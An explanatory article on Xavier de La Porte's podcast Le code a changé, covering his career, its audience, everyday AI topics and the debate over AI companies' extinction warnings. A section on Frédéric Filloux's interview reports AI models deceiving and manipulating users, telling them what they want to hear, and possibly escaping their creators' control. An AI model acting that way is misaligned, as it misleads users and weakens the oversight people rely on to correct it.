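# Xavier de La Porte and his podcast Le code a changé on artificial intelligence and its makers

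## Xavier de La Porte's career and how the podcast works

Xavier de La Porte is a French journalist who covers digital technology and its effects on everyday life. Since 2020 he has presented *Le code a changé* ("the code has changed"), a podcast from the public radio station France Inter. The podcast and the short films based on it cover many subjects besides artificial intelligence, including navigation apps, online ratings, software failures and government websites. De La Porte works mainly through interviews, so many of the opinions in the podcast come from researchers, lawyers and other guests.

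### From France Culture to L'Obs

De La Porte began covering the internet at France Culture, the public station for culture and ideas, where he presented *Place de la toile* (*toile*, "canvas", also means the web). In March 2010 the programme aired on Fridays from eleven to noon. Its website announced subjects in advance so that listeners could comment before the broadcast. The subjects announced that spring included amateur pornography as an aesthetic, the book fair and, for 9 April, data centres.

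De La Porte's only guest in *Internet, logique et finance*, on 12 March 2010, was Giuseppe Longo, a logician in the computer science department of the École normale supérieure in Paris. One listener wrote afterwards that he had never imagined anyone could connect the internet, finance, the theory of knowledge and the foundations of mathematics. Another, who taught economics and finance, planned to play Longo's talk to his students. Someone at the station, signing only as "x", agreed with the teacher that such subjects were worth tackling, but granted that the programme's "theoretical turn" might throw some listeners and said it was a question of dosage. The initial suggests that de La Porte wrote the reply himself, but doesn't prove it.

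He also wrote columns for the station's morning show. In March 2016, C&F éditions, a small publisher in Caen that specialises in digital culture, collected those from the 2013–2014 season in a 508-page book, *La tête dans la toile* ("head in the web"). The same series includes Tristan Nitot's guide to digital surveillance and Olivier Ertzscheid's study of the power of algorithms and the ambitions of platforms.

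He went from France Culture to the news site Rue89 as editor-in-chief. *Xavier de La Porte*, an undated profile from IRCAM, the Paris institute for music and sound research, lists the posts in that order without years, but the dates of the columns suggest that he moved in 2014 or later. He then joined the ideas pages of the weekly magazine *L'Obs*. IRCAM describes him as a journalist there, while the biographical note in *Retour d'utopie* (2023), by Alexandre, Cazals and colleagues, calls him editor-in-chief of the section. The last firm date for his post at the magazine is June 2023, when that book appeared. He was still presenting the podcast in 2026.

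*Retour d'utopie* also contains a first-person essay by de La Porte on how he uses an older book to think about a new problem. C&F put the volume together to mark ten years since it published the French translation of *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, by Fred Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford. Turner's book follows Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968, from the counterculture of the 1960s into the computer business. In an interview in the volume, Turner says he meant to show that the collaborative culture of Cold War military research produced both the computer and the hippies, and he complains that many readers took the book for a story about hippies inventing the computer. Adrian Daub, who teaches literature at Stanford, concludes from Turner's account that Silicon Valley did not betray an early idealism, because technological capitalism and the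 hippie utopia were entangled from the start.

In his essay, De La Porte asks whether Turner's book counts as a classic. He argues that it has lasted, since to his knowledge no later research has overturned it, and that readers can still use it to answer questions Turner had not set out to answer. When De La Porte wanted to understand how Silicon Valley relates to ecology, he went back to Turner's passages on the *Whole Earth Catalog*, expecting to find something there. He did, but he also found pages he had completely forgotten, about Brand's university studies and his view of the world as a set of interdependent ecosystems. He compares the experience, "all proportions kept", to finding echoes of present-day questions in Montaigne.

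La Porte admits in the same essay that he knew the book's reputation before he read it and expected to like it very much. The essay is a tribute written for the publisher of both men, so it is better evidence of La Porte's own habits than of Turner's merits. He admires Turner for combining a concern for the long term with a passion for the present. Turner says in the interview that people in the United States are usually either scholars or journalists, but that he has met people in France who are both. He names nobody, but the description suits La Porte, who edits a magazine's ideas pages and interviews researchers for the radio.

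### How an episode is built

The podcast typically starts with something small and familiar, or at least something a person could go and look at. The Franco-German broadcaster Arte has made films from it, and Arte's series listing for *Le code a changé* illustrates the approach. One film is about why cities look alike and examines the software that architects use. Another looks at where the obsession with giving everything a star rating came from. A third begins with an obsolete pylon in a Belgian field, worth five million euros to the right buyer. Each object leads to a question about who designed a system, who profits from it or how people came to accept it.

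On the podcast, de La Porte puts the same kind of question to a guest, who need not be a technologist. In one recent episode, the lawyer Joël Werba describes, from his own experience, the obstacles on the government platform that foreigners in France use to deal with the administration. De La Porte adds his own commentary around the interviews. According to one irritated listener, some of it is about how to think about the episode itself.

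Longer conversations come out in parts. The podcast database Rephonic's *Le code a changé* lists a three-part interview with Alexandra Pregent, a researcher from Quebec with a postdoctoral post at Université Paris-Saclay. She studies emotion recognition, that is, software that claims to infer what a person feels from face, voice or other signals. The parts run as follows:

- The first, at 32 minutes, introduces the systems and takes them apart.
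- The second, at 21 minutes, turns to their raw material, the data.
- The third, at 15 minutes, reverses the perspective and asks whether the real upheaval might lie somewhere other than in a machine's ability to read emotions.

So the interview moves from the device to what feeds it, and ends with doubts about the question most people would have started with. A listener who plays only the first part hears the explanation but not those doubts. The three parts last 68 minutes in total, slightly more than the old *Place de la toile* slot, which suggests that the long interview with a researcher has survived the move to podcasting, though it is now split into parts. One otherwise happy listener asked why the show publishes part one after part three, and Rephonic does show Pregent's first part at the top of the latest episodes, with the third part below it.

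Descriptions of the show differ on its length and frequency. Waag's *Le code a changé*, an entry in a training resource from an Amsterdam organisation that works on technology and society, gives 15 to 25 minutes per episode and calls the podcast "bi-monthly". Three of the four latest episodes on Rephonic fit that range, and the fourth, the opening of the Pregent interview, lasts 32 minutes. Rephonic labels the show "daily" but counts only 66 episodes in about six years, or eleven a year. Two episodes a month would have produced more than 140 by now, and one every two months about 36. Rephonic's count may be too low, since France Inter's description refers listeners to its parent company, Radio France, for the complete set. Even so, "daily" can only describe short bursts, such as the release of a three-part interview on successive days. It is safest to call the podcast irregular, with episodes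 that usually last 15 to 30 minutes.

### Audience, films and use in training

In its description of the show, France Inter claims more than six million downloads since 2020, or roughly a million a year. That is substantial for a programme about technology and society, but a download only means that an app or a browser fetched a file, so the figure doesn't show how many people listened. One person who hears the whole Pregent interview may account for three downloads, and a phone that fetches every episode automatically may add dozens that its owner never plays.

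Rephonic ranks the show first in technology news on Apple Podcasts in France, 21st in news as a whole and 161st among all podcasts. The show can be first in its category but 161st overall because the technology category is small. These rankings date from an unspecified day in 2026, and such charts change constantly. Abroad, the show ranks 16th in technology news in Canada, where many people speak French, 118th in the United Kingdom and 205th in the United States. Its average rating is 4.8 out of 5, from about 1,400 ratings. People who rate a podcast tend to like it already, so the score is a better guide to the loyalty of regular listeners than to what a newcomer would think.

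Arte's adaptation makes the material available to people who don't speak French. The series has ten films of 13 to 19 minutes, a little under three hours altogether, which Arte plans to keep online until August 2029. It has pages in French, German, English, Spanish, Polish and Italian. The English title is *The Digital World and Us*, and the German, Polish and Italian titles are similar. Only the Spanish title, *El código ha cambiado*, translates the original. The five newest films cover subjects from GPS navigation to conversational AI, a familiar form of generative AI. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of data. Offering the series in six languages widens its potential audience, but Arte gives no viewing figures on the series page.

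There are also signs that people use the podcast for teaching. Waag marks it "essential" in its resource for people who help clients with public services, and files it under AI in public services and platform algorithms. Waag says staff can listen on the way to work, and that the episodes on services that have moved entirely online will give them concrete examples of what goes wrong for clients who cannot use them. It sums up the podcast's lesson as the idea that digital transformation is a social and political process with winners and losers. This wording is Waag's, not de La Porte's. The teacher who wanted to play Longo's talk to his finance students in 2010 had a similar use in mind for the earlier programme.

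The podcast's downloads, rankings and place in a training course show that people can find it and that some professionals trust it, but not that it has changed what people think about technology. Showing that would take other evidence, such as a survey of listeners before and after a series of episodes, or a public debate in which politicians or officials cite an episode.

### Complaints about the host's style

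The listener reviews that Rephonic reproduces contain two complaints about de La Porte. The first is that he talks too much. One listener, who still gave the show four stars out of five, accused him of confusing an editorial with an interview, and thought the France Culture presenter Guillaume Erner did the same. The reviewer felt that this pushed the guest's ideas into the background, and found it odd and rather inhospitable to invite people in order to speak more than they do. A two-star review made much the same point, complaining of self-absorbed tirades.

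The second complaint is that he does not know enough. The two-star reviewer thought the polished presentation hid a lack of knowledge, technique and research, and a one-star reviewer wrote that he knows absolutely nothing about his subjects. A five-star reviewer, by contrast, called the show fascinating and good at explaining what is at stake in new technologies.

These are a handful of comments beside some 1,400 ratings, and some deserve more weight than others. Neither of the reviewers who question his knowledge points to a mistake, so their criticism cannot be checked. He has reported on technology since at least 2010, but that experience alone would not make him a reliable guide to how a particular system works. The complaint about his commentary is more specific, and two people made it independently. It also matters to anyone who wants to quote the podcast, because when a host sets out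 an idea at length before the guest answers, a listener can easily be unsure which of them holds it.

There is no known dated reply from de La Porte to these complaints. The closest he comes to the subject is a chapter about France Culture that he wrote for a collective book on digital culture, seven years before the podcast began. The internet specialist Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2013), who reviewed it in *CultureNum*, thought it excellent. According to his summary, de La Porte describes the station's move from Nagra tape recorders to editing interviews on computers. When a tape ran out, changing the reel interrupted the conversation and gave people a moment to think, a pause that digital recording removed. De La Porte also notes that radio programmes were hard to find online because search engines did not index sound.

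This shows that he had thought about how recording equipment shapes an interview, and that he felt something was lost when a conversation never has to stop, but it doesn't explain why he comments so much in *Le code a changé*.

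## What the podcast says about AI in everyday use

De La Porte's programmes on AI are mostly about systems people already encounter, such as translation software, cameras in public places and chatbots. The table below lists only some of the podcast's AI episodes since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It includes a film about navigation apps because that film shows most clearly how an algorithm can affect people who never chose to use it.

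| Title or guest | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Pregent | Podcast interview in three parts, 2026 | What does emotion recognition software detect, and is that the right thing to worry about? |
| *Traduction automatique* | Arte film, 16 minutes | How did AI change machine translation? |
| *Sous l'œil des algorithmes* | Arte film, 18 minutes | Does AI-assisted video surveillance, tested at the Olympics, strike the right balance between security and freedom? |
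| *Quel cyborg êtes-vous ?* | Arte film, 14 minutes | Do people now merge with machines through language? |
| *Comment Waze nous déroute* | Arte film, 16 minutes, 2024 | What happens to a town when navigation apps send traffic through it? |

The films' arguments can't all be attributed to de La Porte alone. Dimitri Kourtchine directed the one about Waze, for example. The published descriptions of the films and episodes mostly give subjects and questions, so they are not evidence of what de La Porte thinks of ChatGPT or any other AI tool.

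### Emotion recognition

France Inter (2025) listed *Le code a changé* among the podcasts returning with new seasons in 2025–26, and the interview with Pregent followed in 2026. She and de La Porte begin with the systems themselves. The steps below describe the usual design of software that works from faces, and are not a summary of her account:

1. The software finds a face in an image and crops the picture around it.
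2. It measures the positions of points such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, or passes the whole face to a neural network, a program that developers tune with large numbers of examples.
3. The program gives a score to each label on a fixed list. A frowning face might get 0.7 for anger, 0.2 for disgust and 0.1 for "neutral".
4. The software reports the label with the highest score, and whoever bought the system treats it as what the person feels.

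Software that analyses voices cuts a recording into short slices and measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed. The scoring is then much the same.

The scores depend on the training examples, which the second part of the interview covers, according to Rephonic. Some datasets contain recordings of actors performing an emotion on request. For others, developers pay people to label photographs or audio clips. The labels therefore reflect a performance or a labeler's guess, and nobody has established what the person felt. A company that advertises 90% accuracy may mean only that its software agrees with the labelers 90% of the time.

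Suppose a job applicant frowns because she is concentrating. If the onlookers labelled most frowns as anger, the software will probably label her as angry too, and the company's test may count that as correct. More examples of the same kind would only make the software better at predicting what onlookers say. Developers can get closer to the feeling itself by asking people to report their emotions while being recorded, but these reports are slow to collect and aren't always accurate.

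In the third part, de La Porte and Pregent consider whether the ability to read emotions is the real upheaval. The question is worth asking partly because emotion-reading systems can change behaviour even if they don't work. A call-centre worker who knows that software is scoring her voice may force herself to sound cheerful all day, whether or not the score means anything. A person can also become attached to a chatbot that never analyses a face or a voice. These examples illustrate the question and are not Pregent's answer to it.

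The European Union has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A French employer could not legally score the worker in that example. The ban doesn't cover customers, so the same call centre could still analyse the customer's emotions, subject to other rules such as those on personal data.

### Machine translation

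The series sounds most positive about machine translation. Arte describes the early results as very rough and credits artificial intelligence with having "changed everything".

Translation programs have become better at handling words with more than one meaning, such as the French *avocat*, which means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Early programs relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote by hand, and could easily turn *l'avocat est mûr* ("the avocado is ripe") into a sentence about a ripe lawyer. Later programs counted which phrases tended to match in large collections of translated text. Since the mid-2010s, the main services have used neural networks that process the sentence as a whole, so the word for "ripe" makes "avocado" a much more likely choice.

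Anyone who reads both languages can check this kind of progress by comparing the original with the translation. Emotion recognition has no equally simple check, because an observer cannot look up what another person feels. But comparing the texts doesn't reveal every effect of translation software. A translator may lose work because the software is good enough for a client who used to pay for better. And people who can't read the original are often the ones who need the software most, but they will have difficulty spotting a mistake in a fluent translation.

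### Navigation apps and surveillance cameras

The Waze film is about Lieusaint, a town south-east of Paris. Arte reports that the mayor has seen navigation apps divert drivers from the main roads into the town's streets and has warned Waze, but nothing has changed.

A navigation app estimates the current speed on each road, partly from its users' phones, and looks for the quickest route. If a traffic jam raises the journey time on the main road to 15 minutes and a detour through the town takes 12, each driver who follows the app saves three minutes, while the town's residents get the noise and the traffic. The residents can't avoid this by deleting the app from their own phones.

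A town can discourage through traffic from Waze with speed limits or one-way streets, but it then has to pay for a problem that someone else's software created. More accurate traffic prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because the app is already doing what its designers intended. Waze could fairly argue that the roads are public and that spreading cars over more of them may shorten journeys overall.

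The film also features Raphaële Héno of the IGN, France's national mapping institute, who makes a broader criticism. She argues that these apps change how people perceive the land around them by reducing it to optimised routes, which may impoverish their relationship with it. Her claim is harder to test than the mayor's because it would take more than counting cars; it would require evidence about what drivers notice and remember with and without the app.

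The film on video surveillance also deals with software that affects people who haven't chosen it, in this case those who walk past a camera. A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of AI-assisted cameras around the 2024 Paris Olympics and other large events. The software analyses live video for particular situations, such as an abandoned bag or a dangerous surge in a crowd, and alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. The law excluded facial recognition, so the system was supposed to detect events without identifying people.

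Arte presents the film as a question about the balance between security and freedom. The case for the cameras is that no operator can watch hundreds of screens at once, and a few minutes' warning of a crush could save lives. An operator can also check an alert about a bag by sending someone to look, which makes this software easier to assess than emotion recognition.

The civil liberties objection applies even if the software makes no mistakes. A system that works well makes it cheaper to monitor everyone in a public place, and a government that bought it for one purpose may later use it for others. The law also let the trial continue until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended. Supporters could say that a proper test needed more than a few weeks of unusual crowds, while opponents could see the long trial as the beginning of a permanent system.

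### Chatbots and human-machine hybrids

*Quel cyborg êtes-vous ?* ("Which cyborg are you?") is the film most closely related to chatbots. A cyborg is usually a person whose body includes mechanical or electronic parts, such as an implant. The film starts from the question of whether digital technology is transforming our bodies. Arte suggests that, with AI, humans and machines may instead be merging through language.

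For example, someone who needs to send a difficult email might describe the situation to a chatbot, get a draft, change a few words and sign it. The device stays on the desk, but some of the wording and perhaps some of the reasoning came from the chatbot. If the person does this every day, they may start to use the chatbot's phrasing even when they write without it.

The word "cyborg" may be too strong here. People have long used dictionaries, secretaries and phrase books without being called hybrids. Chatbots may differ because they can supply the whole argument as well as the words, and can do so for hundreds of millions of people at once. A similar worry appears in the film on architecture, which links the resemblance between cities to the software that architects use. Researchers can study whether chatbots have the same effect on language, for example by comparing people's unaided writing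 before and after a year of regular use. Arte's description qualifies the claim with "perhaps", which seems right.

The technology has changed since these films. In 2024, when Kourtchine made the Waze film, people used chatbots mainly to get answers and drafts. By the end of 2026, they could hand over a mailbox or a calendar to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself.

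### Does he judge AI by its effects?

Arte's descriptions of the ten films mention AI by name in three cases, and all three films are about uses that already exist. None of the descriptions mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Even the cyborg film, the most speculative, is about what may be happening to people now.

That count is limited evidence because the films are a small selection from the podcast, and television favours subjects that a crew can film, like a street full of cars. A discussion of what AI might become in ten years is much easier to put on the radio. De La Porte has also covered the founders of technology companies and their ideologies, so his interest in AI isn't limited to its everyday uses.

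The podcast's attention to effects isn't specific to AI. Joël Werba's episode is about the government platform for foreigners, which faces growing criticism according to Rephonic's summary. A person who cannot complete an application there has a problem whether or not the platform uses AI. So the podcast's interest in the people a system disadvantages doesn't amount to a special suspicion of AI, and the film on translation presents AI as a clear improvement.

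Employment gets less attention in this group than rights, public space or language. The films on translation and architecture involve professions that software has changed, but Arte introduces them through the quality of translations and the look of cities. The group does not cover what de La Porte thinks AI will do to jobs.

A defender of the approach could argue as follows, though this is a reconstruction and not a quotation from de La Porte. People can observe the effects of a system in use, and they can usually identify a company or public body that could change them. The residents of Lieusaint know which company to complain to, even if it doesn't respond. By contrast, a debate about what AI may become can go on for years without helping anyone dealing with a bad system today. It also tends to favour the people who build AI, because they can claim to know the most about what is coming.

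The best reply is that present uses are a poor guide to systems that improve quickly. Machine translation is a good example from the series. Someone who judged it by its early results would have concluded that it was useful mainly for jokes, and would have been badly unprepared for its later improvement.

Chatbots have improved faster still. In *ChatGPT, quatre ans qui ont changé le monde* (2026), an episode of another French technology podcast, Monde Numérique, marking ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, the presenters describe using AI agents to sort their email before they woke up and to repair a calendar after several flight changes. They also used AI to rebuild a website and create a control panel for a heating system. They discuss a Stanford study that re-examined 50 research results on 20 models and found that some recent models invent fewer bibliographic references, a well-known fault of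 early chatbots. They also discuss the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Little in the way people wrote emails with ChatGPT in 2023 suggested that mathematicians would soon use such systems on problems of that kind.

This reply is convincing against criticisms that depend on a system working badly. A complaint about clumsy translations or invented references may be out of date within a year or two. The reply is much less convincing against the mayor of Lieusaint or the opponents of AI-assisted cameras, whose objections would remain, and might become stronger, if the software improved. Criticisms of emotion recognition fall in between, because better programs could fix some errors but not the difference between the emotion an onlooker labels and what the person feels.

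As AI improves, it also has new effects on everyday life. The presenters on Monde Numérique discuss replies that their agents sent by themselves, and how much permission to give them. A chatbot that only drafted text could embarrass its user if the user sent the draft, but an agent with access to a mailbox can send an embarrassing reply while the user is asleep. Reporting on everyday use is a reasonable way to find such problems if the reporter returns to the subject often and dates each observation. That is difficult for a series whose films stay online for years.

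## What he says about AI companies, their ideas and their warnings of catastrophe

De La Porte is known to have said much less about the people who build AI than he has reported about what their products do. His main known statement about them is his 2023 essay on Fred Turner in *Retour d'utopie*. There is no known dated statement by him on Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Peter Thiel, or on existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently end its control over its future. Such a statement may well exist, since public directories show the titles of only a few of the podcast's 70-odd episodes and he also worked for years at *L'Obs*.

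### Where Silicon Valley's ideas come from

De La Porte uses Turner's history to understand Silicon Valley, and so implies that the origins of the industry's ideas help to explain it. He doesn't claim in the essay that today's executives act on those ideas, and he doesn't discuss AI.

Hervé Le Crosnier and Nicolas Taffin, who run C&F éditions, go further in their introduction to the volume by Alexandre and colleagues. They argue that the preconceptions of people who create systems inevitably leave traces in how those systems work. They think Silicon Valley dreams of reducing politics to a machine, with AI monitoring behaviour, selecting job applicants and managing welfare. De La Porte also appears in the book, but that doesn't mean he shares these views.

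The podcast came close to this theme in 2026, in a series about the French state. Pod Engine, a podcast database, lists three parts, dated 31 March, on how algorithms and AI harden people's relationship with the state. The second is about the politics hidden in the algorithms of Parcoursup, which allocates places in higher education, and of the CAF, the family benefits office. The third is titled *IA et services publics : quand l'administration se rêve machine* ("when the administration dreams of being a machine"). Le Crosnier and Taffin describe a very similar dream, but in this episode it belongs to officials.

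Pod Engine also lists Thomas Le Bonniec among the show's guests. In 2020 he went public about his work for an Apple contractor, where he listened to recordings from the voice assistant Siri. He complained about privacy and the human labour behind an AI product, not about a future superintelligence.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the concern about extinction comes from two overlapping sets of ideas. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and an early backer of work on AI risk. The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* describes how the movement first became known for global health. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell, founded in 2007, recommends charities that prevent malaria or encourage childhood vaccination. A growing share of the movement's attention and money has since gone to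 long-term risks such as AI and nuclear war. The episode's hosts disclose that they started their podcast with a grant from the movement.

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. The newsletter Future Matters quotes the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer on why this view leads people to worry about extinction. They argue that reducing the risk can be highly cost-effective, even if each possible life is given a fairly low value, because so many people will exist only if humanity survives. If 100 billion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100,000 lives on average. They add that we need some understanding of what will reduce the risk for this to hold.

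David Thorstad, the philosopher who appears in the episode, has objected in his academic work that this kind of calculation assumes a long and fairly safe future. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive nine more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to that average. Longtermists can reply that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, but they then need reasons to expect that fall.

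### Prévost's case that apocalypse sells

Thibault Prévost, a freelance technology journalist who has written for the media criticism site Arrêt sur images, argues in *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) that Silicon Valley "sells us the apocalypse" because such talk serves the people who sell AI. He says AI start-ups offer investors an imminent end of the world, in which an almost divine AI can either save humanity or destroy it. Lux Éditeur's catalogue page, *Foreign Rights*, adds that the "techno-oligarchs" play the messiah for political reasons, to keep people in awe and to keep control of the technology.

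The argument is plausible because a warning and a sales pitch can rest on the same premise. An investor who hears that a program could end civilisation may conclude that it could also replace many office workers, and a minister who hears it may ask the companies how to regulate the program.

Lux, the publisher, oversimplifies the events of 2023 when it says that the people who had developed generative AI announced that it could wipe everyone out and called for a moratorium on research. There were two separate texts. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed it while setting up his own AI company, but Altman didn't sign. In May, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't call for a pause. This partly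 supports Prévost's argument, since a company gives up little by signing a warning that makes no demands. But many of the people who did call for a pause had no AI to sell.

Prévost is not among the five guests Pod Engine names, but that list is too short to show whether he has ever been on the show. De La Porte has made no known statement about the book. Both men are interested in the ideas behind Silicon Valley, but someone with that interest could still think the warnings are correct.

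### Filloux and Fournes on losing control

The journalist Frédéric Filloux spent several months investigating alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. In the February 2026 interview *L’IA peut-elle échapper à ses créateurs ?*, he describes it as making a model compatible with "supposed" values, such as decency or harmlessness, which differ between countries and companies. He says a newly trained model is completely uncontrolled and may give out dangerous information.

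Filloux explains that engineers cannot simply program such a model not to do certain things. They look for bad behaviour, then use thousands of targeted questions and answers, known as "golden data", to steer the model away from it. He compares the process to pruning a rose bush, because engineers correct problems as these appear without really understanding what happens inside the model.

He worries most about deception and manipulation. Some models tend to give users the answers they expect, and he thinks that the more powerful the systems become, the less people understand them. His claim that nobody has any idea what happens inside them is too strong. Researchers can identify some of the internal patterns a model uses and change its behaviour by altering them, though they still cannot check a whole model this way. Telling users what they want to hear is also very different from escaping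 human control, and it doesn't prove that models will escape.

Filloux wants academics and other independent experts to examine the models, and he wants an international agency similar in spirit to the one for nuclear energy, because he thinks companies in a global race have strong incentives to move fast. He shares some of Prévost's distrust of commercial motives, but he thinks those motives make the danger more credible.

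Maxime Fournes of the campaign group Pause IA wants more than inspection. The group calls for an international halt to developing the most powerful general-purpose systems until their developers can keep them under control. Such a halt would cost the AI companies a great deal of money, so it is hard to explain the group's campaign as marketing for them.

### Sincerity and self-interest

In *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, an October article for the opinion magazine *Causeur*, Stubbs (2026) writes about senior Silicon Valley figures who have resigned because AI's growing autonomy frightens them. They think it could even kill humanity. Resigning is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because it usually means giving up a salary and some influence. It is weaker evidence if the person keeps valuable shares or leaves to start a competitor, and it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

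Some of those giving the warnings don't work for AI companies. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for stronger controls on AI. In May, Le Grand Continent presented French readers with an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who warns of extinction. He favours cooperating with China on AI safety, even if that means accepting the Communist Party's control over its population in the name of stability. This position seems unlikely to attract American investors. But a sincere warning can also be useful to people with other aims. A leading figure of the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement with followers in Silicon Valley, shared Yampolskiy's argument online.

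Suspicion of the companies themselves is common in French technology podcasts. *OpenAI ferme Sora, Anthropic nous ment, présidentielle 2027 sous IA* accuses Anthropic of using a "strategy of fear" around its model Claude Mythos to become an arbiter of regulation worldwide, starting with Europe. But it also asks whether the exposure of thousands of confidential documents was a calculated stunt or an embarrassing mistake, and a mistake would reveal little about the company's strategy.

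*Mistral frappe fort avec son « Chonk » à un trillion de paramètres* (Colombain and Guglielminetti, 2026) discusses Altman's statement that society would have to accept some harm from AI so that the most powerful models do not stay in the hands of a few companies. Jérôme Colombain found this bold and compared it with the risks people accept from cars. Bruno Guglielminetti suspected OpenAI and its competitors of preparing their message for future investors. He may be right, but Altman was asking people to tolerate risk, whereas Prévost complains about executives who exaggerate it. If both messages are meant for investors, knowing that motive does not help a listener judge which is true.

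### Future risks and present harms

Critics also worry that talk of extinction draws attention from people AI is harming now. Longtermism gives them some grounds for this. Anyone who accepts its calculation about future lives could sincerely conclude that a small reduction in extinction risk matters more than correcting an unfair benefits algorithm, the kind of system de La Porte's March series covers.

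But the two concerns often involve the same defects. The dangerous information and manipulation that Filloux describes can hurt a user today, and independent inspection would help with both. The European Union's AI Act addresses both concerns by restricting emotion recognition at work and placing duties on developers of the most powerful models.

In La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), a discussion that includes the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji, one speaker describes the AI Act as almost harmless and unused. Stubbs says one reason for the lack of regulation in the United States is that Americans fear slowing innovation would give first place to China. That fear works against rules on both present harms and extinction, so it explains weak regulation better than distraction does.

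Some researchers take a middle position. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A benefits office that can quickly find and reverse an automated mistake would be a small example of such resilience, and would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is developed.

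### Beliefs and business

Commentators disagree about how much the founders' ideas matter to what their companies do. Pajot (2025), writing for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, describes the spectacular rise of Silicon Valley's most radical figures with Donald Trump's return to power. If they now have political influence, their beliefs deserve attention. But Weber (2026), in *'Change the World' idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, thinks the industry is losing its idealism and that people will miss it when it is gone. The journalist Jacob Silverman is harsher in The Decoder's *In Silicon Valley, pure capitalism rules again*. He finds "very little moral or political valence" in what technology leaders now say, and senses their relief at being ordinary businessmen again.

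The speakers in La Grande Conversation connect Musk's call in December 2025 to abolish the European Union with a belief that Europe is in decline. They also offer a more prosaic explanation, that the EU has used its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, against his network X. The timing favours the second explanation, because the European Commission had fined X €120 million only days before. But Musk could still hold the belief for other reasons and express it more loudly after a fine.

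The history de La Porte admires contains a similar problem. François Vescia, another contributor to *Retour d'utopie*, points out that Steve Jobs readily borrowed the language of the counterculture but ran Apple in an authoritarian way and opposed unions. Knowing only Jobs's ideals would have helped someone predict his advertising much more than his treatment of employees.
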